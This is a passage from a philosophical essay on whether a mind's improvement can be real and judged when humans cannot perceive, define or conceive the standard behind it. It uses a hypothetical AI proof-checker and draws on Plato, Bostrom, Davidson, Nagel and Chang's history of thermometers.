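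Suppose a listener hears two recordings, A and B, then hears one of them again without a label and has to say which it was. The listener feels unable to tell and guesses. After 16 trials, 12 of the guesses are right. Random guessing would produce 12 or more right answers only 3.8% of the time (2,517 of the 65,536 possible sequences of right and wrong answers). This is fairly good evidence that the listener hears a difference, although no single trial would have shown it.

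If twenty people take the test and all of them guess, there is a better than even chance that at least one will get 12 or more of the 16 right. A poor score is weak evidence that there is no difference to hear, because a listener who can pick the right recording 60% of the time will reach 12 on only about one attempt in six. With 160 trials and a pass mark of 91, which guessers reach about 5% of the time, the same listener would pass about four times in five. Kagan's victim, who reports discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10, would have to make roughly 15,000 reports at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

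A successful blind test shows only that two things differ. The listener may reliably tell A from B without knowing which recording is better. If the staff can tell the revised system's comments from the old ones, they still have to find out whether the new comments are more accurate.

### Three kinds of unnoticed difference

When someone says that nobody can perceive a mind's improvement, the difference may be of three kinds:

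- People miss it in a direct comparison, but can find it with instruments or through its effects.
- Only the changed being perceives it.
- It has no effect on anything.

People can find most of the differences in this section indirectly. Spiekermann imagines a torture victim who feels no change when another torturer joins in, but sees the needle of a voltmeter move. The laboratory's staff could do something similar by planting 10,000 errors in a collection of proofs. If the old version finds 6,100 of them and the new version finds 6,400, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a sample of twenty errors, the expected difference would be less than one. The staff would therefore have missed the gain because they read too few comments, which is no reason to deny it. Other kinds of work may call for proofs or contests instead of a count.

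A difference may also be perceptible to the changed being and to nobody else. People cannot hear a dog whistle, but they can tell that a dog hears it because the dog comes when they blow it. Likewise, if a posthuman says it can now distinguish two shades of red that look identical to us, we can paint cards in both shades, label the backs and shuffle them. If the posthuman repeatedly sorts them correctly, it sees a difference that we don't. The objection that no evaluator perceives any difference is then false, because the posthuman is an evaluator and perceives one.

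Some private differences are harder to test. The posthuman might say that its experiences are richer than before but otherwise behave as it always did. It cannot be in both states at once, so it would have to compare them from memory, and a false memory of a duller past would produce the same report. This is a good reason to be cautious about the report, but the posthuman's life may still be going better even if nobody else can tell.

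The objection is strong against a difference that has no effect on anything. In that case, the changed mind would do nothing differently in any circumstances and would feel no different to itself, and no inspection of its workings would reveal a change. It would be no better at any task, and neither its own life nor anyone else's would be better. A defender could still insist that it had improved, but could not say what the improvement was. An unused ability is different because it would have an effect in some circumstances. Someone who learned to swim and never went near water again would still be able to float if they fell off a boat.

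The laboratory's system announced a new understanding after the change, so it is not in that position. Even if the announcement is false, it is an effect whose cause the staff can investigate.

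## Whether the standard must be defined or even conceivable in advance

The laboratory's staff could test whether their system has become better at finding errors by counting how many planted errors it finds. Suppose they do this, and the system replies that the extra errors it found are only a side effect of its real improvement, a kind of understanding for which humans have no word. The staff do not know what to count next. Someone who accepts the definition form of the objection would say the system's claim means nothing until somebody states the standard. A stricter critic would say the claim can never mean anything if no human could even conceive of the standard.

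### Meno's paradox

The worry that people cannot recognise what they could not specify goes back at least to Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates says he has no idea what virtue is and invites Meno to look for it with him. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something he knows nothing about, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates these questions as a dilemma in which people cannot inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

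The staff seem to face the same dilemma. Either they already grasp the standard, and the improvement is not beyond their understanding, or they don't, and they could see the improvement without recognizing it.

Many searches avoid this problem. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, points out that people who have lost their keys know what they are looking for and will recognise the keys when they see them. A mathematician searching for a geometric proof has never seen it, but knows what it has to prove and how such proofs work. But someone looking for the same keys who knew them only as "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" could pick them up without realising that the search was over.

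Ebrey argues that Meno and Socrates have plenty of beliefs about virtue but lack a definition of it. He therefore disagrees with scholars, including Gail Fine and Terence Irwin, who have thought that Meno's problem comes from having no description to identify what we are looking for. Socrates has made definitions very hard to find. He wants a single account that explains why all the virtues are virtues, and he holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know a part of it such as justice, before knowing what virtue is. These requirements rule out every clue that might have helped the two men recognise the right answer.

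An evaluator doesn't have to accept that a standard must be defined before it can be used. Geach called it a fallacy to suppose that people must be able to define a word before they can know they are using it correctly. Children can often tell that a game is unfair long before they can define fairness.

Later in the dialogue, Socrates questions a slave boy about a square with sides 2 feet long and an area of 4 square feet. The boy has to find the side of a square with twice the area. He guesses 4 feet, which gives 16 square feet, and then 3 feet, which gives 9. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on this line has an area of 8. No whole number or fraction gives the diagonal's exact length in feet, so the boy could not have stated the answer beforehand in any numbers he knew. But he understood "the side of a square twice as big", which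 was enough for him to reject two wrong answers and accept the right one. Socrates says the boy's soul was recollecting what it had once known, but the example doesn't depend on that explanation.

### Fixing a standard by description

People grasp a standard when they understand it well enough to apply it to new cases. They can also fix a standard by description, which means picking it out as whatever fits words they already understand, even if they don't grasp the standard at all. For example, a tourist at a cricket match might say, "The home side is doing better by whatever rules decide this game." This is either true or false, even if the tourist can't follow the play.

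An evaluator of a changed mind might describe the standard as "whatever standard I would endorse if I were better informed". The laboratory's system has then improved if and only if a better-informed evaluator would endorse a standard that ranks the new version above the old one. The claim of improvement therefore has content, even if nobody can find out today whether it is true. Philosophers dispute whether a fully informed self is a coherent judge, but an evaluator can choose a less demanding description, such as "the standard that good mathematicians would use after studying the system's work for ten years".

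Every change is an improvement by some standard. A system that forgot how to add would have improved by the standard of being bad at addition. Descriptions such as "better by some standard" and "better by whichever standard the new version meets" are therefore too weak to be useful, because they are true of any change. A useful description has to fix the standard independently of how the change turned out, so that the change could have failed to meet it.

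A description may also fit nothing, as "the largest whole number" does, or fit several things. The same evaluators might endorse different standards when better informed, depending on the order in which they learned the facts. The claim of improvement may then be true on one standard and false on another.

Even a good description doesn't supply a method for finding what it describes. Someone looking for the nephew's favourite plaything can ask him, but if he is away, they have no way to identify it, even though there is still a fact about which one he likes best. People who raise the definition form of the objection are often right that an evaluator has no method, but wrong to infer that the claim has no meaning.

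### Values we may already have

David Lewis built a description of this kind into a theory of what values are. *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) roughly defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* uses a more specific version, in which your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thinking as clearly as you could. "Want to want" excludes mere cravings, such as that of a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't.

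Bostrom applies this theory to posthuman lives. We are not perfectly acquainted with such lives, since we lack some of the senses and capacities they would involve, and we don't think about them as clearly as possible. There may therefore be things that we neither want nor want to want today, but would want to want under the ideal conditions. According to the theory, our present dispositions already make these things values for us, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. Bostrom concludes that people who explore posthuman values needn't give up their current ones, because the posthuman values may be current values that they haven't yet understood.

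Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), repeats an example from Agar. A man who likes music may not enjoy or understand Bach's Mass in B Minor, but it may still be among his musical values if he would enjoy it once he was properly acquainted with it.

The theory answers the objection that the standard must be defined in advance, because it gives "better for us" a meaning without requiring us to say what the better thing is. It doesn't remove the worry about circularity, since it still starts from present human dispositions. It also provides no evidence that any posthuman life is good. Bostrom (2008) says in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that becoming posthuman might not be valuable even if everyone today judged it desirable. Nobody today is perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with such a life, and people who came closer to that ideal might change their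 minds.

In that essay Bostrom describes a posthuman celebrating a 170th birthday and listening to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music. Readers can understand the comparison without being able to imagine hearing the music. Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine posthuman life concretely "trails off" as we look further ahead.

Bostrom supports the idea that great unknown values exist with a story about a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and tells the others that so large an area probably contains enormously valuable resources. Bostrom thinks that the range of lives open to posthumans is similarly far larger than ours, and so probably includes some very good ones. This is plausible, though Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible. But the tribe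 already knows what timber and fresh water are good for, so it has a standard and doesn't know where to find the things that meet it. The sage would be much less convincing if he promised things whose value was unlike any the tribe had known.

### Vaccari's reply

Vaccari's target is the argument that we should become posthuman because posthuman lives will be better than ours. His reply has four main steps:

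- To say that one life is better than another, we must be able to compare them, so posthuman lives must be continuous enough with ours to share some measure of value.
- If we are to endorse posthumanity for reasons, we must be able to understand those reasons.
- Posthumanity would result from countless choices that people make for different reasons, and nobody can calculate the outcome.
- An unknown cannot be a reason, so this outcome gives us no reason to pursue posthumanity.

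The demand for a common measure is reasonable, but Vaccari also wants a continuity that we can imagine, which is a stronger requirement. People can compare two 200-dimensional hyperspheres by volume without being able to picture either. Bostrom assumes only that some pairs of lives are comparable and leaves open whether all are.

One of Vaccari's own examples helps his opponents with the second step. He writes that he might not know what kite-surfing is like but could agree to try it because it is safe, it will be fun, and he likes flying and taking risks. He understands these reasons without knowing the experience. A posthuman life could likewise be attractive for reasons we understand, such as better health or a better memory, even if we couldn't imagine living it.

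His argument about calculation is stronger. He cites the philosopher Russell Powell, who expects people with different religions, cultures and tastes to use genetic engineering in different ways, perhaps making humanity more biologically diverse. He also cites I. Glenn Cohen's example of a hundred people competing for a fixed supply of some good, such as jobs. If fifty of them enhance themselves, the rest may have to follow to keep up, including people who would otherwise have refused. The outcome may be one that nobody chose and few people wanted. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who predicts that posthumanity as a whole will be beneficial. It has little bearing on the laboratory's system, because that system has already changed and the staff can keep the old version for comparison.

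The last step is correct about something wholly unknown. If all we know about a door is that there may be something behind it, the possibility of a hidden good is no reason to open it, since a hidden evil is just as possible. But we often know something about a thing without knowing what it is. A woman who inherits a locked box from a jeweller has a reason to open it, even though she can't say what is inside, because she knows that jewellers often keep valuable things in boxes. People considering a posthuman life would need to know a similar fact about it, and the mere possibility that it contains values we cannot appreciate is not enough.

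Vaccari's conclusion about reasons may therefore be right even if posthuman lives would in fact be better, just as the woman would have had no reason to open the box if she had known nothing about its owner. He also concludes that posthumanity is an unintelligible concept, but this doesn't follow. We have to understand "the outcome of all these choices" to see that nobody can calculate it.

He again draws on Agar for a better objection to Bostrom's use of Lewis. Posthumans with a very keen sense of smell might savour the scent of dog excrement. It would be strange to infer that we already value this scent and should alter our children so they can enjoy it. Agar also compares Bostrom to someone prepared to buy a house "sight unseen".

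The example about smell shows a gap in the theory. Lewis's ideal conditions should reveal what a person is disposed to value without changing it, but someone who needs new senses to become acquainted with a thing may also end up with new tastes. The man who comes to enjoy the Mass after many hearings has the same ears as before, so we can say he was disposed to value it all along. If surgeons had to rebuild both his hearing and his capacity for pleasure, it would be more natural to say they gave him a new value. In many posthuman cases, it would be hard to tell whether the change had revealed an existing value or created a new one. Bostrom can still say that some posthuman values may already be ours, but an evaluator cannot assume this about any particular value.

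### Acting on a value you only partly grasp

Bostrom tries to make new values acceptable by treating them as old values that we haven't recognised. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can rationally pursue a value that really is new to them. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) discusses projects such as learning to appreciate classical music, which people begin before they can fully see what is good about them. She developed the idea in her book *Aspiration* (2018).

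One of Callard's examples compares two students in a music class. The first cares only about getting a good mark. The second wants a good mark too, and may promise herself chocolate for listening to a whole symphony, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her to appreciate music. She cannot explain what she hopes to gain in a way that satisfies her. If she said she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't yet have. If she said she was listening for the mark, she would sound like her classmate. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, quotes Callard's solution, that the second student acts on a "proleptic" reason, a single reason with two "faces". One reflects what appeals to her now, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become.

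If Callard is right, Vaccari has overlooked a state between understanding a value and knowing nothing about it, in which people can learn as they go. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* describes how people considering parenthood imagine it, try to learn about it and spend time with children. The decision to go ahead is one moment in a longer process, and much of what they learn comes before it.

Katsafanas doubts that this requires a special kind of reason. He used to detest running but liked being outdoors and having time to clear his mind. As running became easier, he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running for itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and the balance of those reasons changed. This criticism doesn't help Vaccari, because if ordinary reasons can lead someone to a value they didn't grasp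 at the start, how they could rationally pursue it is even less mysterious.

But Katsafanas also notices that Callard's learners always have models to follow, and that none of them tries to appreciate something nobody else values. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, adds that Callard's examples make sense only because the learners already have some grasp of what they are after. Callard writes that the learner's ignorance "runs all the way down", but Wolfson replies that if this were literally true, it would be hard to see why the learner had begun. A music student is more convincing if she has heard something that caught her interest and wants to hear more. Wolfson contrasts such learners with a tired city dweller who longs to start a farm but knows nothing about farming, and who he suspects is acting more on fantasy than reason.

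A learner can often do without a teacher. Wolfson observes that people can acquire a taste for wine on their own if they don't care whether anyone else detects the same flavours. The first composer to write in a new style has no teacher of that style, but can hear whether each attempt comes closer to the sound he wants. However, people who learn alone can fool themselves more easily, because nobody else can tell them that the supposed value is an illusion.

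Doing without even a partial grasp of the value is harder. In the film *The Karate Kid*, which Wolfson mentions, the hero waxes his teacher's car without seeing what this has to do with karate. He can rationally continue because he trusts his teacher, and he at least knows what karate is. Someone with no grasp of a value would have to rely on the teacher's word for everything, including whether there was anything to learn.

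Someone with neither a teacher nor a partial grasp of a value can still explore, as people wander around a strange town. But she cannot aim at the value or tell whether she is getting closer to it, so Callard's account gives her no help. New college students who don't know which subject they will come to love still have teachers, because the college employs people who already love each subject it offers. The first posthuman to discover a value might have no one like this to learn from.

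The laboratory's staff are better off, because they know what it is to understand a proof and have a possible teacher. They could ask the system to explain the smallest part of its new understanding, and then check whether they notice things in proofs that they missed before. If they learn nothing, the explanation may be bad, the staff may be too slow, or there may be nothing to learn.

### Languages that nobody could translate

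The stricter critic has in mind progress that humans could never approach, however good their teachers. The best-known argument that such talk is meaningless is in Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson was attacking the idea that different cultures or periods might organise experience so differently that neither could make sense of the other, and wasn't writing about posthumans.

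Davidson assumed that each conceptual scheme, or way of organising experience, goes with a language. If two languages can be translated into each other, their speakers share a scheme. A scheme wholly beyond us would therefore belong to a language that we could not translate at all. Davidson then asked what would make it a language. One answer is that it organises the world in its own way. Organising a wardrobe means arranging the shirts and shoes inside it, and a language that organises the world must likewise distinguish between things in it. If these are anything like the things we talk about, we can start to translate the language. Another answer is that the language fits the facts, which amounts to saying that most of what its speakers believe and say is true.

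This leaves the idea of a language that is largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson thought we don't understand this idea. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must give the conditions under which each of its sentences is true. For French, it would include the statement that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. We can write such a statement in English only by translating the French sentence. Davidson took Tarski's account to express our best understanding of truth, and concluded that we cannot make sense of truth in a language apart from translation.

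Davidson also considered languages that we can translate only in part. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a passing ketch and calls it a yawl (another kind of two-masted boat), she may have misjudged the position of a mast, or she may use the word "yawl" differently from us. To decide between these explanations, we have to assume that most of her other beliefs are true. He inferred that we can identify a difference in concepts only if we agree about most other things.

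Davidson's argument might fail for a chain of translations. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. Small differences would add up, as they did with Luce's cups of coffee. A machine that repeatedly improves itself might produce a similar series, in which each version understands the next but humans understand only the first. Davidson answered that if a Saturnian seemed to be telling us that he was translating Plutonian, we should wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. This is a good reason for caution, but if the same Saturnian had often interpreted accurately between two languages we know, we would have some reason to believe him about Plutonian.

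### People who remain nine years old

Even if Davidson is right that we can explain what truth is only for languages we can translate, his argument doesn't show that we could express every truth.

Thomas Nagel objects in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that something can be true even if a whole species could never conceive of it. He notes that people with a permanent mental age of nine will never understand the general theory of relativity, and asks us to imagine a whole species like this, with no one more capable in their world. They could have a language, and the theory could be true of their world, but none of them could ever conceive of it. If one of them became a philosopher and guessed that there are truths his species cannot understand, he would be right, and a colleague who called the idea meaningless would be wrong. Nagel thinks that we may be in the same position compared with other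 possible beings.

A defender of Davidson could correctly point out that we know what these people are missing only because we understand relativity ourselves, but relativity would be true even if we weren't there to understand it. A better defence is that the two languages overlap. The nine-year-olds could translate much of what we say, such as "shut the door" or "that star is brighter than this one". Nagel's example shows that a species may lack the concepts for some truths, but not that there could be a language with nothing in common with theirs.

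Nagel's example is also about physics, and values may be different. On Lewis's theory, whether something is a value for the nine-year-olds depends on whether they would want to want it if they were perfectly acquainted with it. If nothing could acquaint them with the pleasure of advanced mathematics without turning them into very different people, there may be no fact about whether they would want to want it. Nagel's example is therefore good support for the claim that a mind could become better than us at discovering truths, including truths we cannot conceive. We would need a further argument about what makes a life good to conclude that its life would be better for one of us.

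Colin McGinn called the relevant kind of limit "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp some things that monkeys cannot. McGinn argued that humans are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. When we introspect, we find experiences but not their connection with the brain, and when we examine a brain, we find no experiences. He thought that neither method could give us the concept we need, but insisted that the property may still be real and natural.

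Many philosophers reject McGinn's conclusion about consciousness, but his example is useful even if he is wrong. The phrase "the property of the brain that explains consciousness" picks out something by description, and we understand the phrase whether or not we could ever grasp the property itself. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons because it doesn't understand the questions about them either, whereas we do understand questions about consciousness. Understanding the questions gives us some hope of understanding the answers, but no guarantee. One of Nagel's nine-year-olds could ask why a clock on a satellite doesn't keep the same time as one on the ground, and never be able to follow the explanation.

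### Too big to hold in mind, or beyond human concepts

People who call an improvement inconceivable may mean quite different things:

- No single human can hold the standard in mind at once, although humans can understand every part of it.
- No human can form the concepts that the standard requires, but some other mind could.
- Nothing connects the improvement with anything that humans understand.

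A standard whose only difficulty is its size is still meaningful. Bostrom's hypersphere and library examples concern limits of this sort. Suppose a posthuman wrote out its standard in ten million pages of plain English. A person who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would need 57 years to finish, and would have forgotten most of the beginning by then. A hundred people could divide up the pages and finish in about seven months. No member of the group would have the whole standard in mind or be able to evaluate alone, but together they could state it, look up the parts that applied to a particular case, and so serve as the evaluator.

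A standard that requires concepts beyond any human is harder to deal with, but Nagel and McGinn give good reasons to think that such concepts are possible. Davidson's argument doesn't rule them out if we can translate enough of the other mind's language to know that it has beliefs and reasons. We can also talk meaningfully about the standard if we can identify it by its effects. For example, a machine might choose between scientific theories by a quality that no human can grasp, and the theories it chose might nearly always make better predictions than the ones it rejected. "The quality this machine selects for" would then be a good description of the standard, and we could sensibly ask whether a later version detected that quality better.

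Davidson's argument is strongest against an improvement that has no connection with anything we understand. Even so, the general claim that there are improvements no human could ever describe may be meaningful, and even true, like the nine-year-old philosopher's guess. But if nothing about a particular change is connected with what we mean by "better", we have no more reason to call it better than to call it worse or anything else.

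Enthusiasts sometimes come close to such a claim. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) quotes Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which an imaginary posthuman says that it could call itself happy or blissful, but that these words describe human experience and its feelings are far beyond them. Readers can still make sense of the letter if they take the posthuman to mean something like happiness but much better. If its state had nothing in common with happiness, or with anything else we care about, readers could not tell whether to envy it.

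The laboratory's system has at least used the word "understanding". If it means anything like what the staff mean, its new state should help it do some of what people can do when they understand a proof, such as explain why it works or see what else follows from it. If the system denies any such connection, the staff can reasonably reply that it has chosen the wrong word.

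## Judge a new standard by the present one

The staff have told the laboratory's system that if it understands proofs better, it should be able to explain why they work. Suppose it produces some explanations and the staff find them excellent. Someone who accepts the circularity form of the objection will say the staff have learned only that the system's explanations suit people like them. The staff decided what makes an explanation good, and they used their own understanding to judge whether the system had given one.

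The staff have to use their own minds to check their minds. This is true of everyone who measures anything, yet people have still discovered that some of their standards were wrong. So people who rely on a standard can sometimes correct or replace it.

### The problem of the criterion

The Pyrrhonian sceptics of the ancient world noticed that people disagree about almost everything, including how to settle disagreements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* presents their difficulty, known as the problem of the criterion, as a pair of claims:

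- We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
- We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true.

If both claims are correct, we can't know anything. We could check sight against touch, but then touch would need checking too, and we would soon run out of sources.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in the twentieth century and named two ways of answering it. A methodist starts with a general method for telling true beliefs from false ones and accepts whatever passes. A particularist starts with particular things that seem plainly known, such as "I have two hands", and judges methods by whether they get these right. Chisholm was a particularist, and he admitted that he couldn't defend this choice without begging the question.

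A methodist about intelligence would adopt a definition and accept every ranking it produced. A particularist would start with clear cases, such as a reader who spots a real gap in a proof and one who misses it, and would reject any definition that ranked the second reader above the first. The particularist has the easier task, because people are surer of some cases than of any definition. But judgments about clear cases can be mistaken, so an evaluator should be ready to revise them too.

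### When relying on a faculty is harmless

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asked whether anyone can justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable. Suppose we test eyesight by collecting a thousand beliefs people formed by sight and counting how many were true. To check each one, we have to look again. We therefore rely on eyesight in accepting the premises, even though none of them assumes the conclusion that eyesight is reliable. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

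He was fairly optimistic about such arguments. If eyesight is in fact reliable, and we don't have to prove this before trusting it, the premises are justified and can justify the conclusion. He later conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could argue the same way. If crystal balls are reliable, their users can establish this from the balls' record, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether to trust one.

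The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented a driver called Roxanne to show what can go wrong when a gauge is checked only against its own readings. Roxanne has never tested her fuel gauge. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Thomas Reid made a similar point in the eighteenth century, saying it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

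Any gauge would have passed Roxanne's procedure, including one stuck at "full". A better test would be to fill the tank at a petrol station. If it holds 50 litres and the gauge reads "half", it should take about 25 litres to fill. She would still rely on her eyes to read the pump, and on her memory and arithmetic, but this test would expose a stuck gauge.

An evaluator can therefore ask whether the thing tested would have passed even if it were bad. Philosophers have proposed a related condition, sensitivity, as part of the definition of knowledge. The proposal is unpopular, partly because it rules out some ordinary knowledge gained by generalising from experience, but sensitivity is still a good thing to check for in a test.

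A faculty can even fail a test that it carries out itself. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if our eyesight made random errors, we would notice because we would keep seeing things that contradicted each other. We would not notice if it made the same error every time, so looking twice only helps catch random errors.

We can't independently test everything at once. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the things we take for granted in any inquiry to hinges, which must stay put for the door to turn. Crispin Wright developed this into the view that we are entitled to trust our basic faculties without evidence. Critics reply that this shows only that trusting them is practical, which the sceptic never denied. They may be right, but the same scepticism applies equally to the judgement that a cup is on the table and to the reasoning of anyone who raises the circularity objection, so it gives us no particular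 reason to doubt judgements about posthumans.

The laboratory's staff would make Roxanne's mistake if they asked the system whether its new standard was better and recorded the answer as evidence. They would make it more subtly if they counted an explanation as good whenever they enjoyed reading it. Hiding errors in proofs and counting how many the system finds is a different kind of test because it could give a disappointing result, even though the staff designed it.

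### Humans as the yardstick of evolution

Biologists have had a similar dispute about whether evolution makes progress. People used to rank animals by how closely they resembled humans, which guaranteed that humans came first. The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson discussed this practice in *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949). He considered several measures of progress and denied that evolution always brings it, but he thought people could reasonably use humans as a point of reference if they admitted they were doing so. In a passage that AZ Quotes reproduces from a 1967 edition, he calls humans the highest animal but says that there is "no trend solely in the right direction" and that people must supply the purpose that evolution lacks.

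In *Evolutionary Success* (2023), the biologist Daniel McShea objects to calling whatever evolution favours "success" or "progress" when the neutral word "trend" is available. He suspects that writers choose the other words to make certain trends sound good. His complaint is fair against anyone who infers that a feature is good because evolution has produced more of it, but it doesn't apply to Simpson's practice of stating a standard openly and then applying it.

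The economist Amartya Sen raised a different doubt in *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, published in the London Review of Books. He thought that Darwin's idea of progress focuses on how excellent a species is, when we might care more about how well its members live. A species could become faster and cleverer while its members became more miserable, just as Cynthia the con artist's drug improved her perception without necessarily improving her life.

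Judging improvement by a human standard is circular if the standard is resemblance to humans. No other species could ever beat us, and every change that took a posthuman further from us would count as a decline. But a standard isn't circular merely because humans devised it. People choose and define the standard for sharp eyesight and measure it with instruments they built, yet eagles beat them easily. Yann LeCun has suggested that tests of general intelligence measure how closely something resembles us. That would be a serious criticism of a test that does measure resemblance, but it doesn't apply to a test merely because humans wrote it.

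### How people came to trust thermometers

People replaced a crude standard of temperature with a finer one, even though they had only the crude one to check it against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) explains that scientists could not put a number on heat until they had decided what could count as a fixed point and how to compare different instruments.

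People first judged temperature by touch, which can tell boiling water from ice but can also contradict itself. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, such as a tube of liquid that rises as it warms, shows that one thing is hotter than another but gives no numbers. People had reason to trust thermoscopes because the liquid generally rose in things that felt hotter. Yet in the lukewarm water the liquid stands at one height, so users could conclude that their hands were wrong. They didn't have to give up touch altogether, because it had been right in the clear cases and they could explain that it failed in this one because each hand had adjusted to the water it came from.

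To turn thermoscopes into numbered thermometers, instrument makers needed fixed points. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked his thermometers by his own standards. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course slides on Chang's book, defines a fixed point as a phenomenon that always takes place at the same temperature. A thermoscope is enough to start looking for one, even though the task seems to require a thermometer. Anyone can put a thermoscope into melting ice on many different days and see whether the liquid returns to the same mark. Boiling water gave less consistent results, because it can get hotter than its usual boiling point before it bubbles. The steam above it was steadier, and makers learned to use that instead.

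Suppose a thermometer maker marks water's freezing point 0 and its boiling point 100, and divides the space between them equally. Thermometers with different liquids then agree at both ends but disagree in the middle. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. To know which is right, we would have to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, but we can't test that without already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws), and it is a precise form of the circularity objection.

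The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to solve it in 1772. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel should produce a temperature halfway between the two, or 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. He decided that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

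De Luc's method replaced an unproved assumption about mercury with another, that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. The chemist John Dalton doubted the assumption about water and said mixing water was of little use until somebody settled the question. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and a rival theory implied that they were colder.

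In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this comparability. Regnault made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass and compared them with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of enclosed air. Two of his mercury thermometers gave these readings in degrees Celsius:

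| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled with air at different densities. At the freezing point, the pressure in one was 763 millimetres of mercury and in the other 583. Up to about 340 degrees, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 of a degree. He concluded that people should use only air thermometers to measure temperatures above 100 degrees.

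Regnault could reject mercury thermometers at high temperatures without knowing any true temperature, because readings of 360.5 and 354 cannot both be right for the same bath. This reasoning assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. He thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove the principle, but that people cannot accept anything that violates it as real.

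Regnault used mercury thermometers, the kind he was discrediting, to measure the temperature of the air in his air thermometer's thin tubes. Chang argues that this was legitimate, which makes it especially useful against the circularity objection. The tubes held so little air that a small error in its temperature hardly mattered. Mercury thermometers agreed well between 0 and 100 degrees, and their failure at the temperatures in the tubes was not severe. Regnault was also testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them. He could therefore use the old standard where it worked to build a new one that corrected its errors elsewhere.

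Regnault's test of comparability has limits. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320 degrees. Instruments of each type could agree perfectly among themselves even if the two types contradicted each other, and the test could not then show which type to trust. Regnault also did not show that air expands evenly. Later physicists, following William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), defined temperature by a general theory of heat and used it to make small corrections to gas thermometers.

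His tests also stopped at about 340 degrees, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured kiln temperatures by how much small pieces of clay shrank, although he had no good reason to think clay shrinks evenly with temperature. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. NYU reports that Chang judges each of the critics' standards to be as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength to be that they agreed with each other.

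### Whether intelligence is like temperature

Three conditions made it reasonable to let the new standard for temperature overrule the old:

- Overlap: both standards covered some of the same cases and mostly agreed about them.
- Independent agreement: instruments that differed in their construction gave the same results beyond the range of the old standard.
- Explained disagreement: where the standards conflicted, people could find out why the old one had gone wrong. Mercury thermometers disagreed, for example, because different kinds of glass expand differently.

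Overlap is easy to arrange for a mind that can still do human tasks. Before trusting a new measure of skill at finding errors, the staff can apply it to textbook proofs and check that it ranks beginners below experienced mathematicians. If it doesn't, they shouldn't trust it on harder proofs, but even a measure that passes might fail on those, as mercury did at 350 degrees.

Some disagreements can also be explained. Suppose the system marks as mistaken 50 steps that the staff had always thought correct. These are false alarms according to the staff's original answer key. When the staff look again, they see that 40 of the steps really were wrong. They have used their present standard to correct their earlier use of it, so they should change the key. They can't yet explain the other 10 disagreements, and the system may be mistaken about those steps.

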